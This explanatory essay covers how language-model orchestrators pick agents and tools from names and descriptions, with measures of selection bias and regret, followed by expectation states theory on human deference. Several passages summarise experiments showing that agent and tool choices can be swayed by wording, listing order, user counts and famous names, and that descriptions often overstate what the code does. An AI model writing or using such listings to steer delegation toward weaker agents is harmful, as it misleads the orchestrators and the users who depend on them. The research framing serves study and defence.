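# How language-model orchestrators choose agents by name and description

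## What an orchestrator sees when it assigns a task

An orchestrator is a language model that splits up a task and decides which agent or tool gets each part. A language model is a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions, follow instructions and write code. A tool is a function or outside service that a model can call, such as a calculator or an airline's reservation system. An agent is a language model set up to carry out tasks, often with its own tools. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists three components of an agent: the model, the tools, and the instructions that define how the agent behaves. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) adds the surrounding software, which turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back and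 keeps a memory of earlier steps.

Organisations often end up with several agents because their departments automate separately. An agent that processes new employees then needs another to open computer accounts and a third to set up payroll. In one common arrangement, a central orchestrator breaks up the job, assigns the parts and combines the results. The other agents generally cannot see the whole task, so a poor choice of specialist affects all the work that follows. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents can struggle to assess each other's competence.

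An orchestrator delegates by choosing an agent or tool and handing it a task. It usually chooses after reading only the candidate's metadata, which consists of a name, a description and a parameter schema (the list of input fields a tool accepts and how they are arranged). Someone else wrote that text, sometimes the party that wants the work. It is an open question how much the orchestrator's choices depend on the metadata's wording and how much on the candidates' ability.

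### Booking a flight through A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard that lets agents find and call one another, even across companies. Google released it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. According to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), version 1.0 came out in March 2026 and more than 150 organisations support the standard. Every A2A agent has an agent card, a file in which its provider states its name, description and skills. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* compares it to a business card.

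Suppose an employee asks an assistant for a flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes the steps that follow. The orchestrator first needs addresses where it can look for candidate agents. A2A has no search mechanism, so the addresses may come from the user's request, from a configuration written by a developer, or from a registry, which is a catalogue of cards maintained by an organisation. A registry can narrow the candidates before the model reads anything, because a query can ask for a particular skill or tag and get back only the matching cards.

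The orchestrator then requests the card from each address. A public agent's card is normally a file at a fixed path on the provider's web domain. Software puts the provider's descriptions from the card's free-text fields alongside the employee's request in the model's context window, the text the model works from when it produces its next output. The sample card in *A2A protocol*, a guide from the software vendor Tyk, describes a "Corporate Flight Booking Agent" that "handles domestic and international flight reservations". One of its skills is booking a flight given an origin, a destination and exact dates. The model compares this card with any others it has and chooses an agent, and the orchestrator sends the task to the address on that agent's card without a human reviewing the card at any step.

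The orchestrator receives a task number, status reports (submitted, working, completed or failed, among others) and eventually a result, such as a booking confirmation. These can show whether the agent reported success, but they arrive only after the orchestrator has assigned the task.

The sequence is shorter inside a single developer's system because the developer has already listed the candidates. Google's *Multi-Agent Systems in ADK*, part of the documentation for its Agent Development Kit, gives an example in which a coordinator can pass work to either of two agents. One is named Booker, with the description "Handles flight and hotel bookings", and the other is named Info and answers general questions. When the user types "Book a flight", the coordinator's model should produce a function call whose only argument is the name Booker. The kit intercepts the call, looks up the agent with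 that name and switches control to it.

### What the listing contains and who writes it

Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a comparable standard for connecting models to tools. Ghumare writes that MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another. Many systems use both. The flight agent that accepts the employee's task over A2A may well search for seats by calling a tool over MCP, which it has to choose from its own list of tools.

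| Listing | Text the model reads | Contents | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | Name | A short label for the agent | The agent's provider |
| | Description | A short account of its purpose | The agent's provider |
| | Skills | For each skill, an identifier, a name and a description, with optional tags and sample requests | The agent's provider |
| | Provider (optional) | The organisation behind the agent | The agent's provider |
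| MCP tool | Name | The label by which a model calls the tool | The developer of the tool's server |
| | Description | What the tool does | The developer of the tool's server |
| | Parameter schema | The input fields, such as origin, destination and date | The developer of the tool's server |

The skills field has the most detail of these, and Ghumare says it is the part a routing agent reads when deciding whether to send work. He calls the sample requests in it "closer to product copy than to documentation".

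An A2A card has fourteen fields, eight of them required. Apart from the four in the table, they cover technical details such as the version number, network addresses, accepted formats and login methods. The misleadingly named "capabilities" field covers protocol features, such as whether the agent can stream its output, rather than how well the agent performs. No field is designated for a success rate, test result or customer rating. A provider can include such a figure in the description, but it is still the provider's own claim about itself.

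The A2A specification allows an optional cryptographic signature on each card, which lets a client check who published the card and whether anyone has altered it since. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card may still contain false claims about what the agent can do. The specification gives no guidance on judging a card's trustworthiness beyond checking that its fields have the right form.

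The orchestrator cannot see the candidate's code either. This is deliberate in A2A, which treats the other agent as opaque and does not give the client its tools, memory, underlying model or internal plan. An early version of the specification from Google already listed cooperation between agents without access to one another's internals as a goal. This helps companies that want to offer an agent without opening up their software or data, but it also means that an orchestrator cannot inspect a flight-booking agent to check whether it can book flights. A developer who wants the model to see a track record has to collect one separately, as researchers have done in experiments with measured performance profiles.

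Public A2A agents are still rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 agent cards. Most delegation by description therefore probably happens inside systems that one company or developer controls, and the vendors' documentation is the best guide to what the model reads in those systems.

### What vendors tell developers about names and descriptions

Names and descriptions "directly influence orchestration", according to IBM's *Agent descriptions and instructions*, which covers its agent-building product, watsonx Orchestrate. IBM tells developers that supervisor agents, its term for orchestrators, rely on descriptions to route tasks to the right collaborator. It recommends short names that are specific to the field of work and avoid generic words like "helper".

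IBM also recommends lowercase names with underscores between words over names with capitals in the middle, because it says the former "usually work better with routing agents". It offers no measurements. If the advice is sound, the way a name is written affects whether an agent is assigned tasks, even though it doesn't change what the agent can do.

IBM gives more detailed advice on descriptions. It says developers should state when to use an agent, which actions it performs and where it must stop, and should keep its scope distinct from those of neighbouring agents. It also advises them to treat the description as instructions to the model that will read it. This is sensible where one company owns both the orchestrator and the collaborators, but an outside provider who follows it is writing instructions for somebody else's model.

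Anthropic's documentation describes a similar design for Claude Code, a programming assistant that can hand side tasks to "subagents". Claude uses each subagent's description to decide when to delegate. Only a name and a description are required, and Anthropic asks for short descriptions because they all take up room in the context window. Claude Code shows a warning when the descriptions of a user's own subagents total more than 15,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Further detail belongs in the subagent's own instructions, which load only when it runs. The orchestrating model therefore chooses a subagent without seeing those instructions, an arrangement that saves space and has little to do with secrecy between companies.

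OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* has the shortest listings. It distinguishes handoffs, in which a specialist takes over the conversation, from agents used as tools, in which a manager keeps control and calls the specialist like any other function. The manager sees each agent used this way as a tool with a name and a one-line description. For handoffs, OpenAI advises giving each specialist a narrow job and a "short and concrete" description. In its own code sample for a handoff, however, a triage agent can choose between a billing agent and a refund agent that have names but no descriptions.

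Google asks for distinct descriptions, and its *Developer’s guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK* says work is transferred to a specialist "based on the descriptions you provide". Google also asks for clear instructions to the coordinator on when to transfer, and in the flight example those instructions assign bookings to Booker by name. A developer who knows all the candidates can settle many choices this way in advance, but not when the candidates are agents the developer doesn't know, whose cards arrive with the request.

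In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the description is the most important factor in selection, according to the training text *Enhancing productivity with Generative AI*. Other factors include the name and the input and output parameters, which have their own names and descriptions. An early version of Copilot Studio's selection feature, covered in Microsoft's *Orchestrate copilot topics and actions with generative AI (preview)*, drafts default descriptions for existing conversation topics. Microsoft considers these often good enough but recommends revising them. Claude Code will also write a subagent's name and description on request. Microsoft cautions that an agent given a task outside its design may return incomplete or irrelevant answers, and makes whoever configures the system responsible for ensuring that agents can handle the tasks they receive.

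Research systems work similarly. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built an orchestrator for planning problems such as scheduling meetings and published its prompt, the model's standing instructions. The model is to read the agents' descriptions, look over the current draft of the plan and "decide which agent is best suited to act next". It has more information than in the commercial examples, because the prompt also contains error logs showing what is wrong with the plan and a list of the agents it has already picked. The list is meant to keep the selection varied and doesn't include scores for how well each agent did.

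### Fixed workflows and trained routers

Some systems use a fixed workflow, in which the developer decides in advance which agents run and in what order. Google's kit, for example, has ready-made components that run agents one after another, side by side, or in a loop until some condition holds. The model doesn't choose the agents in these workflows, so rewording a description can't change which agent gets the work. Trombino, Pecorella and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* that fixed workflows suit only predictable requests, because calling every agent each time is wasteful and a fixed subset will fail on anything outside its scope.

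Choosing agents by description can handle requests that nobody foresaw, but only if the descriptions contain the right words. Trombino and colleagues imagine an employee whose door badge has stopped working. Office management is responsible for badges, but its description mentions only things like desks and meeting rooms, while the tech support agent's mentions malfunctions, so the orchestrator is likely to pick tech support. Longer descriptions would fix this case, but they would still leave things out and would add to the cost of every request. Trombino and colleagues instead propose that an unsure orchestrator ask all the candidates whether they can handle the request. Each candidate checks its private documents and answers yes or no. This gives the orchestrator fresher information, though it still comes from the candidates.

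A trained router learns from outcomes instead. Developers run the candidates on many tasks, score the results and fit a model that predicts which candidate will succeed on a new one. La Malfa and colleagues state the aim of such a choice formally. In simplified notation it is

$$a_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{a} \, p(a)$$

where *p(a)* is the probability that the solution to a randomly drawn task comes out right when the orchestrator picks agent *a*. The best agent is simply the one with the highest expected success rate. They note that this is a multi-armed bandit problem, the textbook case of a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, who can find the best machine only by playing and keeping count. Their published prompt does no such counting; it asks a model to judge from descriptions and the state of the plan. Counting needs scored results on comparable tasks, which an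 agent that published its card this morning does not have. An old record can mislead as well, because a software update may change how an agent behaves, and Reid and colleagues advise testing again after each one.

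## When relying on a description is a mistake

When an agent has no track record, its description may be the only evidence an orchestrator can use. Relying on it is a mistake only if the orchestrator favours the agent for a bad reason or passes over a better agent. Four terms help distinguish these two errors.

A surface cue is a feature of a candidate's listing, such as its name, wording or position, that can change without changing what the candidate does. Demonstrated competence is measured success on tasks like the one the orchestrator has to assign. For example, the word "reliable" in a flight agent's listing is a surface cue, while a record of completing 90 of its last 100 test bookings is demonstrated competence at booking flights.

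Selection bias is a steady preference among candidates for reasons unrelated to their usefulness for the task. This definition follows *BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which studied how models choose between APIs, services that software can call over the internet. Misallocation is giving a task to one candidate when another available candidate could do it better. A single choice can be a misallocation, but selection bias shows up only over many choices. Either can occur without the other.

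### Five cases

Selection bias is easiest to see when a model chooses between identical tools. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of tools with the same functions, descriptions and parameters. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, correctly called the tool listed first in 80.2% of test cases and the one listed second in 13.6% (it could call both). Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, correctly called the first tool in 76.7% of cases and never the second. No task went to a worse tool, so any loss fell on the provider of the tool listed second.

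An accurate description, however, can be a good reason to choose an agent. Suppose one flight agent can issue refunds and another cannot, and both are described accurately on their cards. An orchestrator that reads the cards and sends a cancellation to the agent with refunds has chosen well. The line about refunds is still a surface cue, because the provider could delete it without changing the agent. Surface cues can be informative, so following one is not in itself an error.

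*TRUSTDESC* (2026), which presents a system that generates tool descriptions from the tools' code, offers some evidence of this. In its experiment, models chose between original tools, one from each of 12 MCP servers, and degraded copies of them. When a copy lacked only the security checks, the generated descriptions moved choices toward the original, but models still chose the copy between 32.5% and 45.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

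A true boast can be irrelevant to the task. A flight agent's card might correctly state how many people use its parent company's services, even though most of them book only hotels. When Faghih and colleagues added a user count to one of two identical tools, GPT-4.1 used that tool about a quarter more often than the other, while Qwen2.5-7B's choices barely changed. The count was not a good reason to prefer either tool, since they were the same. Outside an experiment, the relevance of a user count is harder to judge. A large user base is some evidence that a service works, because people tend to abandon services that fail. A boast causes only selection bias when it changes the choice between equally good agents, but it also causes misallocation when it leads the orchestrator to pass over a better one.

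False claims of skill can lead an orchestrator to misallocate a task without selection bias. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used an automated checker built on a language model to compare tools' descriptions with their code. It flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools, or 9.93%. The most common inconsistency, at 35.4% of the flagged cases, was a description that promised more than the code delivered. For example, one tool was described as searching local and cloud files, but its code searched only local ones. An orchestrator that sends this tool a cloud search has misallocated the task if another tool could have done it. This is not selection bias, because the ability to search the cloud was a relevant reason to choose the tool, even though the claim was false. If no candidate can search the cloud, the call fails, but the orchestrator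 has not misallocated the task.

A well-known name may carry useful information. An airline's own booking agent may have better access to its seats than a stranger's agent, so an orchestrator that recognises the airline from its training text has good reason to prefer it. The same preference is selection bias when the name makes no difference to the service. In experiments by Faghih and colleagues, mentioning a famous company or person raised GPT-4.1's use of one of two identical tools by 9% to 44% relative to the other.

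Models also don't always choose the most familiar name. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) compared the consumer brands that models name with the ones they choose. When asked simply to name a brand, a model gave its usual one in 89% of answers, but when it had to choose, it picked that brand only 31% of the time. For coffee, the most common answer across models changed from Starbucks to Stumptown. Choosing a coffee brand is very different from delegating to an agent, but the result suggests that a model may not select the name it mentions most readily.

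An experimenter can detect selection bias without knowing how good the tools are, if the tools are all the same. Detecting misallocation takes more work, because someone has to run all the candidates on the same tasks, including those the orchestrator didn't choose.

### Measuring the bias and measuring the loss

Blankenstein and colleagues measure selection bias by comparing each candidate's actual share of the choices with an equal share. For *K* candidates, where candidate *i* receives a share *Pᵢ*, the measure is

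$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

This is the total variation distance between the actual shares and equal shares, which is the fraction of tasks that would have to move to make the shares equal. The sum is halved because each moved task would otherwise count twice, once for the candidate that loses it and once for the candidate that gains it. The distance is 0 when every candidate gets the same number of tasks and reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/*K*, when one candidate gets them all. That maximum is 0.5 for two candidates and 0.8 for five, so scores from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable.

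The order of the list also affects the shares, so Blankenstein and colleagues ran each request five times, rotating the list to put each of the five APIs first once. They calculated a separate distance for positions in the list. The average of the two distances was between about 0.25 and 0.38 for the models they tested.

Suppose now that three flight agents succeed on 90%, 70% and 50% of bookings, and that an orchestrator gives them 20%, 30% and 50% of the work. The expected success rate is

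$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.64$$

Choosing at random would give 70%, and always choosing the best agent would give 90%. The orchestrator does worse than random choice, even though its distance from equal shares is only 0.17.

| Way of choosing | Shares for the 90%, 70% and 50% agents | Expected success | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator above | 20%, 30%, 50% | 64% | 0.17 |
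| The same shares reversed | 50%, 30%, 20% | 76% | 0.17 |
| At random | One third each | 70% | 0 |
| Always the best agent | 100%, 0%, 0% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Always the worst agent | 0%, 0%, 100% | 50% | 0.67 |

The distance depends on how unequal the shares are, regardless of which agents get the larger ones. An orchestrator that always picks the best agent scores 0.67, the same as one that always picks the worst. The distance therefore indicates bias only among equally good candidates, where there is no reason for the shares to differ.

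Candidates that advertise the same function may not be equally good. Blankenstein and colleagues built ten groups of five APIs by finding listings with similar text, asking GPT-4 to remove any API that could not do the same job, and checking the groups by hand. These steps establish that the APIs in each group advertise the same function, but not that they are equally fast, accurate or dependable, so some of the unequal shares could, by luck or otherwise, have favoured the better service.

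The loss from misallocation needs a measure that includes ability. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, use regret, a standard quantity in the study of repeated choices. In simplified notation, for *T* tasks,

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_{a}\mu_{a,t} - \mu_{a_t,t}\right)$$

where *μ* is the expected reward from giving task *t* to a particular agent, and *aₜ* is the agent chosen. In the flight example the reward is a successful booking. Over 100 tasks, the 30 given to the middle agent each lose 0.2 of an expected success and the 50 given to the worst each lose 0.4, which makes a regret of 26 bookings. Random choice has a regret of 20 and no selection bias at all. Equal treatment of unequal agents still sends two thirds of the work to the wrong place.

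### The argument and where it could fail

The case against delegating by description has five premises:

1. Orchestrators see text about candidates, not their performance.
2. Changing the text alone changes the choice.
3. The text is a poor guide to ability.
4. So tasks go to worse agents.
5. Providers write the text and gain from being chosen, so they can exploit the bias.

The standard listings fit the first premise well. Shi and colleagues found no description for 11.3% of the tools they collected, which leaves the orchestrator with only a name and a parameter schema. But a track record can also be written down and given to the model, and models can read one. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models logs of two tools, one with a success rate of 80% to 93% and the other of 50% to 70%. When the accompanying memory note was irrelevant, the models named the worse tool in only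 0.4% of cases, even after the better one had just failed by chance.

Some systems already supply such information. *Symphony-Coord* (2026) describes a router that combines the match between task and candidate with reputation, response time and current load. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) first had orchestrators choose models from descriptions based on public information. Results improved when they added lessons and model profiles drawn from earlier runs. The profiles came with other advice, so better model choices may not explain all of the improvement.

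The premise is therefore about how developers build orchestrators today, and a survey of working systems could establish how many show the model measured results. It is harder to know whether models would still follow the record when a worse candidate has a more attractive description. Nakayashiki described the two tools as interchangeable and called the log authoritative in the instructions, so the text gave the model no reason to go against the numbers. Choi and colleagues also found that models building up a record from scratch often settled on one peer within a few rounds, sometimes the worse one. An experiment could test whether the record outweighs the description by giving the better record to the candidate with the plainer description.

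Orchestrators choose agents by reading their descriptions, so changing the text should change the choice. In the door-badge example from Trombino and colleagues, a fuller description ought to send the request to the right department. A changed choice therefore doesn't show by itself that the orchestrator made a mistake. Experiments with identical tools avoid this difficulty, because wording then gives the model no good reason to prefer one tool. However, one could object that the model has to break the tie somehow, and that any way of doing so is harmless to the user.

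The relevant evidence would come from tools of unequal ability. Researchers could measure two tools' success rates, make the weaker one's description progressively more favourable, and find how large a gap in success rate the wording can outweigh. Few users will notice if that gap is one percentage point, but a gap of 30 points would be serious.

A description may be the only information available about a tool, but even an accurate one doesn't show how well the tool works. Of the tools in Shi and colleagues' sample that had a description to check, nearly nine in ten had code that does what the description states. A tool can meet that standard and still do the task badly half the time.

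Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSearchBench*, tested ability more directly and found that ranking agents from their text usually beat random order but fell far short of a perfect one. They collected nearly 10,000 agents from public marketplaces, ran candidates on 2,952 concrete tasks and had ranking systems order 20 strong agents from their text. They scored the top five places out of 100, with 100 for a perfect order. Random order scored 51. The best system, based on GPT-5.2, scored about 65, and one older system did slightly worse than random.

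The size of that gap depends on how the test was designed. Every system started from agents already known to perform well on the task, and descriptions may be much better at ruling out hopeless candidates than at ranking good ones. But Wu and colleagues also favoured descriptions by writing the tasks from the agents' own documentation and giving less credit to agents that succeeded at something they hadn't advertised. A fairer trial would take requests from real users, run good and bad agents on all of them, and compare the ranking by description with the ranking by results.

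**From poor evidence to worse agents.** The fourth premise does not follow from the other three. If attractive wording is unrelated to ability, choosing by wording is as good as choosing at random, which gives 70% success in the flight example. Success drops to 64% only if the weaker agents have the more attractive listings. But providers of good agents may write better descriptions, and then choosing by description could be comfortably better than choosing at random.

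There is also some evidence that choosing a better agent makes little difference to the finished work. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models the option of passing parts of their tasks to one another, and varied what they were told about their peers. With some kinds of information, the models chose the strongest peer more often, but average quality stayed flat over 23,375 task runs. The models delegated at most 0.41 times per task on average in any of the three sets of tasks, so the choice of peer had few chances to affect the results.

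The same study estimated that ideal delegation could raise success by 15 to 31 percentage points. This is an optimistic upper limit because it assumes that the whole task goes to the peer with the best earlier record on the relevant skill, and that this peer performs as well as before. The estimate also combines the effects of choosing the wrong peer and of keeping work that should have been delegated. To measure the effect of choosing the wrong peer separately, researchers would need systems that delegate often, and would need to run the same subtasks on the agents that were not chosen.

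**Exploitation by providers.** Providers can make money by being chosen. Blankenstein and colleagues cite RapidAPI, a marketplace that handles more than 9 billion requests a month and recommends a minimum price of $0.00003 per request. At that price, the requests would bring developers at least $270,000 a month, although nobody knows what share comes from language models.

The incentive to mislead is much weaker inside a single company, the likely setting for most delegation by description, because whoever writes a misleading description is also harmed when the task fails. Many inaccurate descriptions are also accidental. Shi and colleagues point to documentation that developers did not update when the code changed. In an open market, a provider that wins work it can't do may lose its reputation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) discusses public registries that would record evidence about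 agents alongside the agents' own claims. It warns, however, that reputation can favour established providers and be slow to reflect problems such as an agent leaking private data without leaving a clear trail.

Laboratory experiments can show that exploiting the bias is possible, but market data is needed to show whether it is profitable. Researchers could match the edit histories of public listings to changes in code, traffic and task success. If providers reword their listings without changing the code and take work away from agents that perform better, they are exploiting the bias. If the gains disappear once customers see the results, or once competitors reword their own listings, the problem is smaller than the experiments with identical tools suggest.

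## How human groups decide whom to defer to

Jurors and members of new project teams also have to judge one another's ability before seeing any results. Expectation states theory, which the sociologist Joseph Berger developed with colleagues at Stanford, explains how they do this and why their judgements so often depend on rank, sex or occupation.

The theory concerns deference, which means changing one's own answer towards another's. Deference differs from delegation, since a juror who gives way to a doctor on the jury hasn't handed the doctor a task. But both involve guessing who will do well, often with little information.

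*Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1971) starts from more than a dozen earlier studies of groups whose members differed in status. On ward rounds at a psychiatric hospital, the most passive resident doctor participated more than the most aggressive nurse. In B-26 bomber crews, pilots had more influence over decisions than navigators, who had more than gunners. Pilots had this advantage even when they were wrong or the task had little to do with flying.

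### From a visible difference to influence

The theory covers groups whose members share a task with better and worse answers, want a good answer, and have to weigh each other's views to reach it. It makes no predictions about casual conversation among friends.

A status characteristic is a socially valued attribute from which people infer ability. Specific status characteristics, such as reading ability, create expectations about particular tasks. Diffuse ones, such as sex, education or military rank, also create a general expectation, for example that people with more education are cleverer.

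Suppose a surgeon and a hospital porter who have never met serve on the same jury. Their occupations become salient, meaning jurors can use them as information, just because they differ. A shared characteristic becomes salient only if people connect it with the task, according to *Status Organizing Processes*, a later review of the theory by Berger, Rosenholtz and Zelditch (1980). For example, two surgeons on a jury would probably not think about surgery when weighing each other's views on a burglary.

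The jurors then treat occupation as relevant to the verdict, although surgeons have no special training in judging testimony. Berger and colleagues call this the burden of proof, because people use a status difference unless they already believe it is irrelevant to the task. For example, someone who believes that academic rank has nothing to do with basketball won't infer that a professor plays better than a student.

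Next, the jurors form performance expectations from occupation and any other differences among them, such as age or sex. These are beliefs, often unspoken, about how useful another member's contributions will be. People also form such beliefs about themselves, and the theory compares these with their beliefs about others. The surgeon may feel more able than the porter but less able than a retired judge.

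These expectations affect who speaks, whom the others listen to and whose view prevails. The other jurors ask the surgeon for an opinion more often, and the surgeon makes more suggestions and gets more approval for them. If the two disagree, the porter is more likely to give way. The porter has probably formed the same expectations as everyone else and doesn't have to be silenced.

The result then seems to confirm the group's expectations. A porter whom nobody consults has few chances to say anything useful, while the surgeon's frequent and well-received remarks look like evidence of good judgement. A group could discover its mistake if it learned which of its decisions were right, but a jury seldom does. Watching people perform may not reveal the mistake either. In *Status in Experimentally Produced Groups*, Sherif, White and Harvey (1955) created two small groups and gave them an unstructured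 task. Each member's standing in the group influenced how the others estimated that member's performance.

Hesitation may help keep this cycle going, because slow answers can look like a lack of ability, but the evidence is mixed. A 1985 experiment by Ridgeway, Berger and Smith found that a person's relative status predicted how quickly they responded to a problem. In *Testing the Strict Dependence Argument*, Burrill (2018) had participants switch partners so that their relative status changed. Those who began with low expectations of themselves took longer to give their initial answers, but not their final ones, and switching partners did not change response times as the theory predicts.

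Sociologists also disagree about the burden-of-proof assumption. *Status Characteristics and Performance Expectations* (2002) argues that the theory applies it in a way that contradicts the theory's own idea of a general expectation, and proposes a version that makes different predictions for many situations.

### The sergeants' experiment

Berger, Cohen and Zelditch tested the theory on 180 US Air Force staff sergeants in a study published in the *American Sociological Review* in 1972. All the participants were staff sergeants, but the experimenters told each one that his partner was either a captain, who ranks higher, or an airman third class, who ranks lower. Partners could not see each other, and the experimenters said the partner came from a distant unit, so that nobody would defer out of fear of a superior.

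On each trial, the sergeant looked at a large rectangle made up of small black and white rectangles and decided whether more of its area was black or white. The experimenters had chosen patterns for which people picked each colour about half the time. They told the sergeants that the task measured "contrast sensitivity", that this ability was unrelated to art or mathematics, and that every pattern had a correct answer. The sergeant made a first choice, saw what was supposedly his partner's choice, and then made a final one. A machine controlled this feedback, so the experimenters could decide when the partners appeared to disagree. They measured how often each sergeant stayed with his first answer after a disagreement.

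Of the 180 sergeants, 65 learned only their partner's rank. Another 58 also learned whether their own score on an army classification test was higher or lower than their partner's, and the experimenters made sure the scores matched the ranks. The remaining 57 heard, in addition, that people with higher scores did better on the contrast task.

| What the sergeant knew | Stayed when the partner was an "airman" | Stayed when the partner was a "captain" | Difference |
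|---|---|---|---|
| Rank only | 81% | 75% | 6 points |
| Rank and relative test score | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| Rank, score and a stated link between score and task | 88% | 74% | 14 points |

All three differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but the rank-only result is weak by itself. Out of roughly 38 disagreements, sergeants partnered with an "airman" stayed with their own answer 30.7 times on average, and those partnered with a "captain" 28.7 times. The published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 1.3 for this difference of 2.0, so it could easily be due to chance. The differences in the other two groups are 3.4 and 5.3 responses, with similar standard errors, and are much harder to attribute to chance.

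Most of the sergeants' answers did not change. Even those who thought they were working with a captain kept about three quarters of their first choices. The experiment had no group that believed their partner was another staff sergeant, so it can't show whether the "captain" lowered the sergeants' confidence or the "airman" raised it.

In 1968, Moore tested the burden of proof more directly by telling 85 students at a two-year college that their partner came from either a nearby high school or Stanford. About half were also told that students from the more prestigious school in their pair did better at the task. Students who thought they had the higher educational status changed their answers less often, and the effect was about the same whether or not they had been told that school predicted performance. The burden of proof predicts this result, but with only 20 to 23 students in each group,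 Moore could have missed a moderate difference.

Sociologists had used the design for decades to measure deference among people before Barkett (2026) adapted it to language models in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*.

### Calculating how often people give way

In 1977, Berger and three colleagues published the theory's formal model, which represents a group as a network. Links connect each person to their status characteristics, the characteristics to beliefs about ability, and those beliefs to success or failure at the task. A chain of links from a person to an outcome is a path, and shorter paths have more effect on expectations.

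Several formulas exist for the strength of a path. The one that Burrill uses, from work by Fisek and colleagues in 1992, gives a path of *i* links the strength

$$f(i) = 1 - \exp\left(-2.618^{\,2-i}\right)$$

This comes to 0.632 for two links, 0.317 for three, 0.136 for four, 0.054 for five and 0.021 for six.

When a sergeant is partnered with an airman and rank is all they know about each other, two paths connect the sergeant to an outcome of the task. The first has four links, from the sergeant to the higher rank, to high general ability, to high ability at the contrast task, and to success. The second has five, from the sergeant to the higher rank, to its opposite, the lower rank, to low general ability, to low ability at the task, and to failure. The second path also counts in the sergeant's favour, because having the higher rank rules out having the lower one.

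The model combines favourable paths as

$$e^{+} = 1 - \prod_{i}\left(1 - f(i)\right)$$

where the product runs over all the favourable paths. Unfavourable paths combine in the same way but with a minus sign, and the person's expectation value *e* is the sum of the two parts. For the sergeant,

$$e = 1 - (1 - 0.136)(1 - 0.054) \approx 0.183$$

The airman has the same two paths with the signs reversed, so the airman's value is −0.183. The difference between the two values, which the theory calls the expectation advantage, is 0.366. These figures match Burrill's worked example, which uses gender instead of rank.

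Multiplying the terms gives each extra characteristic a smaller effect than the one before. If the sergeant were also better educated than the airman, the advantage would rise to 0.664, somewhat less than double. If the airman were better educated instead, the paths would cancel and neither would have an advantage. Two experiments in 1970 supported the idea that people combine conflicting information instead of ignoring some of it. Participants with one high and one low ability score kept their answers less often than those with two high scores, but more often than those with two low ones.

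A second formula turns the advantage into behaviour:

$$P(\text{stay}) = m + q\,(e_{\text{self}} - e_{\text{other}})$$

Here *m* is the probability that someone keeps their answer when neither person has an advantage, and *q* is how strongly expectations affect that probability. In *A Program for Calculating P(S) in Complex, Asymmetric Status Structures*, Walker (1999) uses this formula with three versions of *f(i)*. In an example with several status characteristics, the versions predict that the favoured person will keep their answer 70.1%, 71.0% or 70.2% of the time, so the choice between them makes little difference there.

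The values of *m* and *q* matter much more. *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees* (Thye and Kalkhoff, 2009) lists estimates of both for 28 studies, including the sergeants' experiment. The highest *q* is from Markovsky, Smith and Berger (1984), and the lowest is from Foschi and Lapointe (2002). The table below applies some of these values, and those from Walker's example, to one status difference.

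| Source of *m* and *q* | *m* | *q* | Higher-status person stays | Lower-status person stays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeants' experiment | 0.789 | 0.060 | 81.1% | 76.7% | 4.4 points |
| Walker's example | 0.660 | 0.100 | 69.7% | 62.3% | 7.3 points |
| Highest *q* (1984) | 0.576 | 0.220 | 65.6% | 49.5% | 16.1 points |
| Lowest *q* (2002) | 0.541 | 0.005 | 54.3% | 53.9% | 0.4 points |

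The first row is close to the 81% and 75% observed for sergeants who had only rank information. This is not an independent test, because the estimates of *m* and *q* come from the same experiment.

### Why the size of the effect varies

All 28 estimates of *q* are positive, which is good evidence that status affects deference in this kind of experiment. The median is 0.095, which would give a difference of about 7 percentage points in the case above, so the effect of a single characteristic is usually modest. Some of the variation in the effect is unrelated to status.

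Kalkhoff and Thye (2006), in *Expectation States Theory and Research*, carried out the first formal meta-analysis of these experiments. They analyzed 26 experiments and found that seemingly unimportant details, such as the use of video or computers, changed the size of the effects. Their 2009 update reached the same conclusion. Compared with the original laboratory set-up, *q* was about 0.041 higher in studies where partners introduced themselves over closed-circuit television and about 0.054 lower in studies that used one particular computer program. In the sergeant's case, these shifts would widen the predicted difference by 3 points or narrow it by 4, which is large for an effect of about 7 points.

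The equipment may not be the cause. Only four of the 28 studies used the computer program, and Foschi, who co-developed it, was an author of three. Differences in the participants or in the status information they received could explain part of the result. Thye and Kalkhoff also found substantial variation that none of their measures explained.

Another concern is that researchers often exclude people who see through the deception or don't take the task seriously. Thye and Kalkhoff left out of their analysis one study that had excluded half its participants. Among the rest, those that excluded more people had a lower *m*, perhaps because the excluded participants were those who ignored their partners. Exclusions had no detectable effect on *q*, so they probably don't account for the influence of status.

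### Whether work groups recognise their experts

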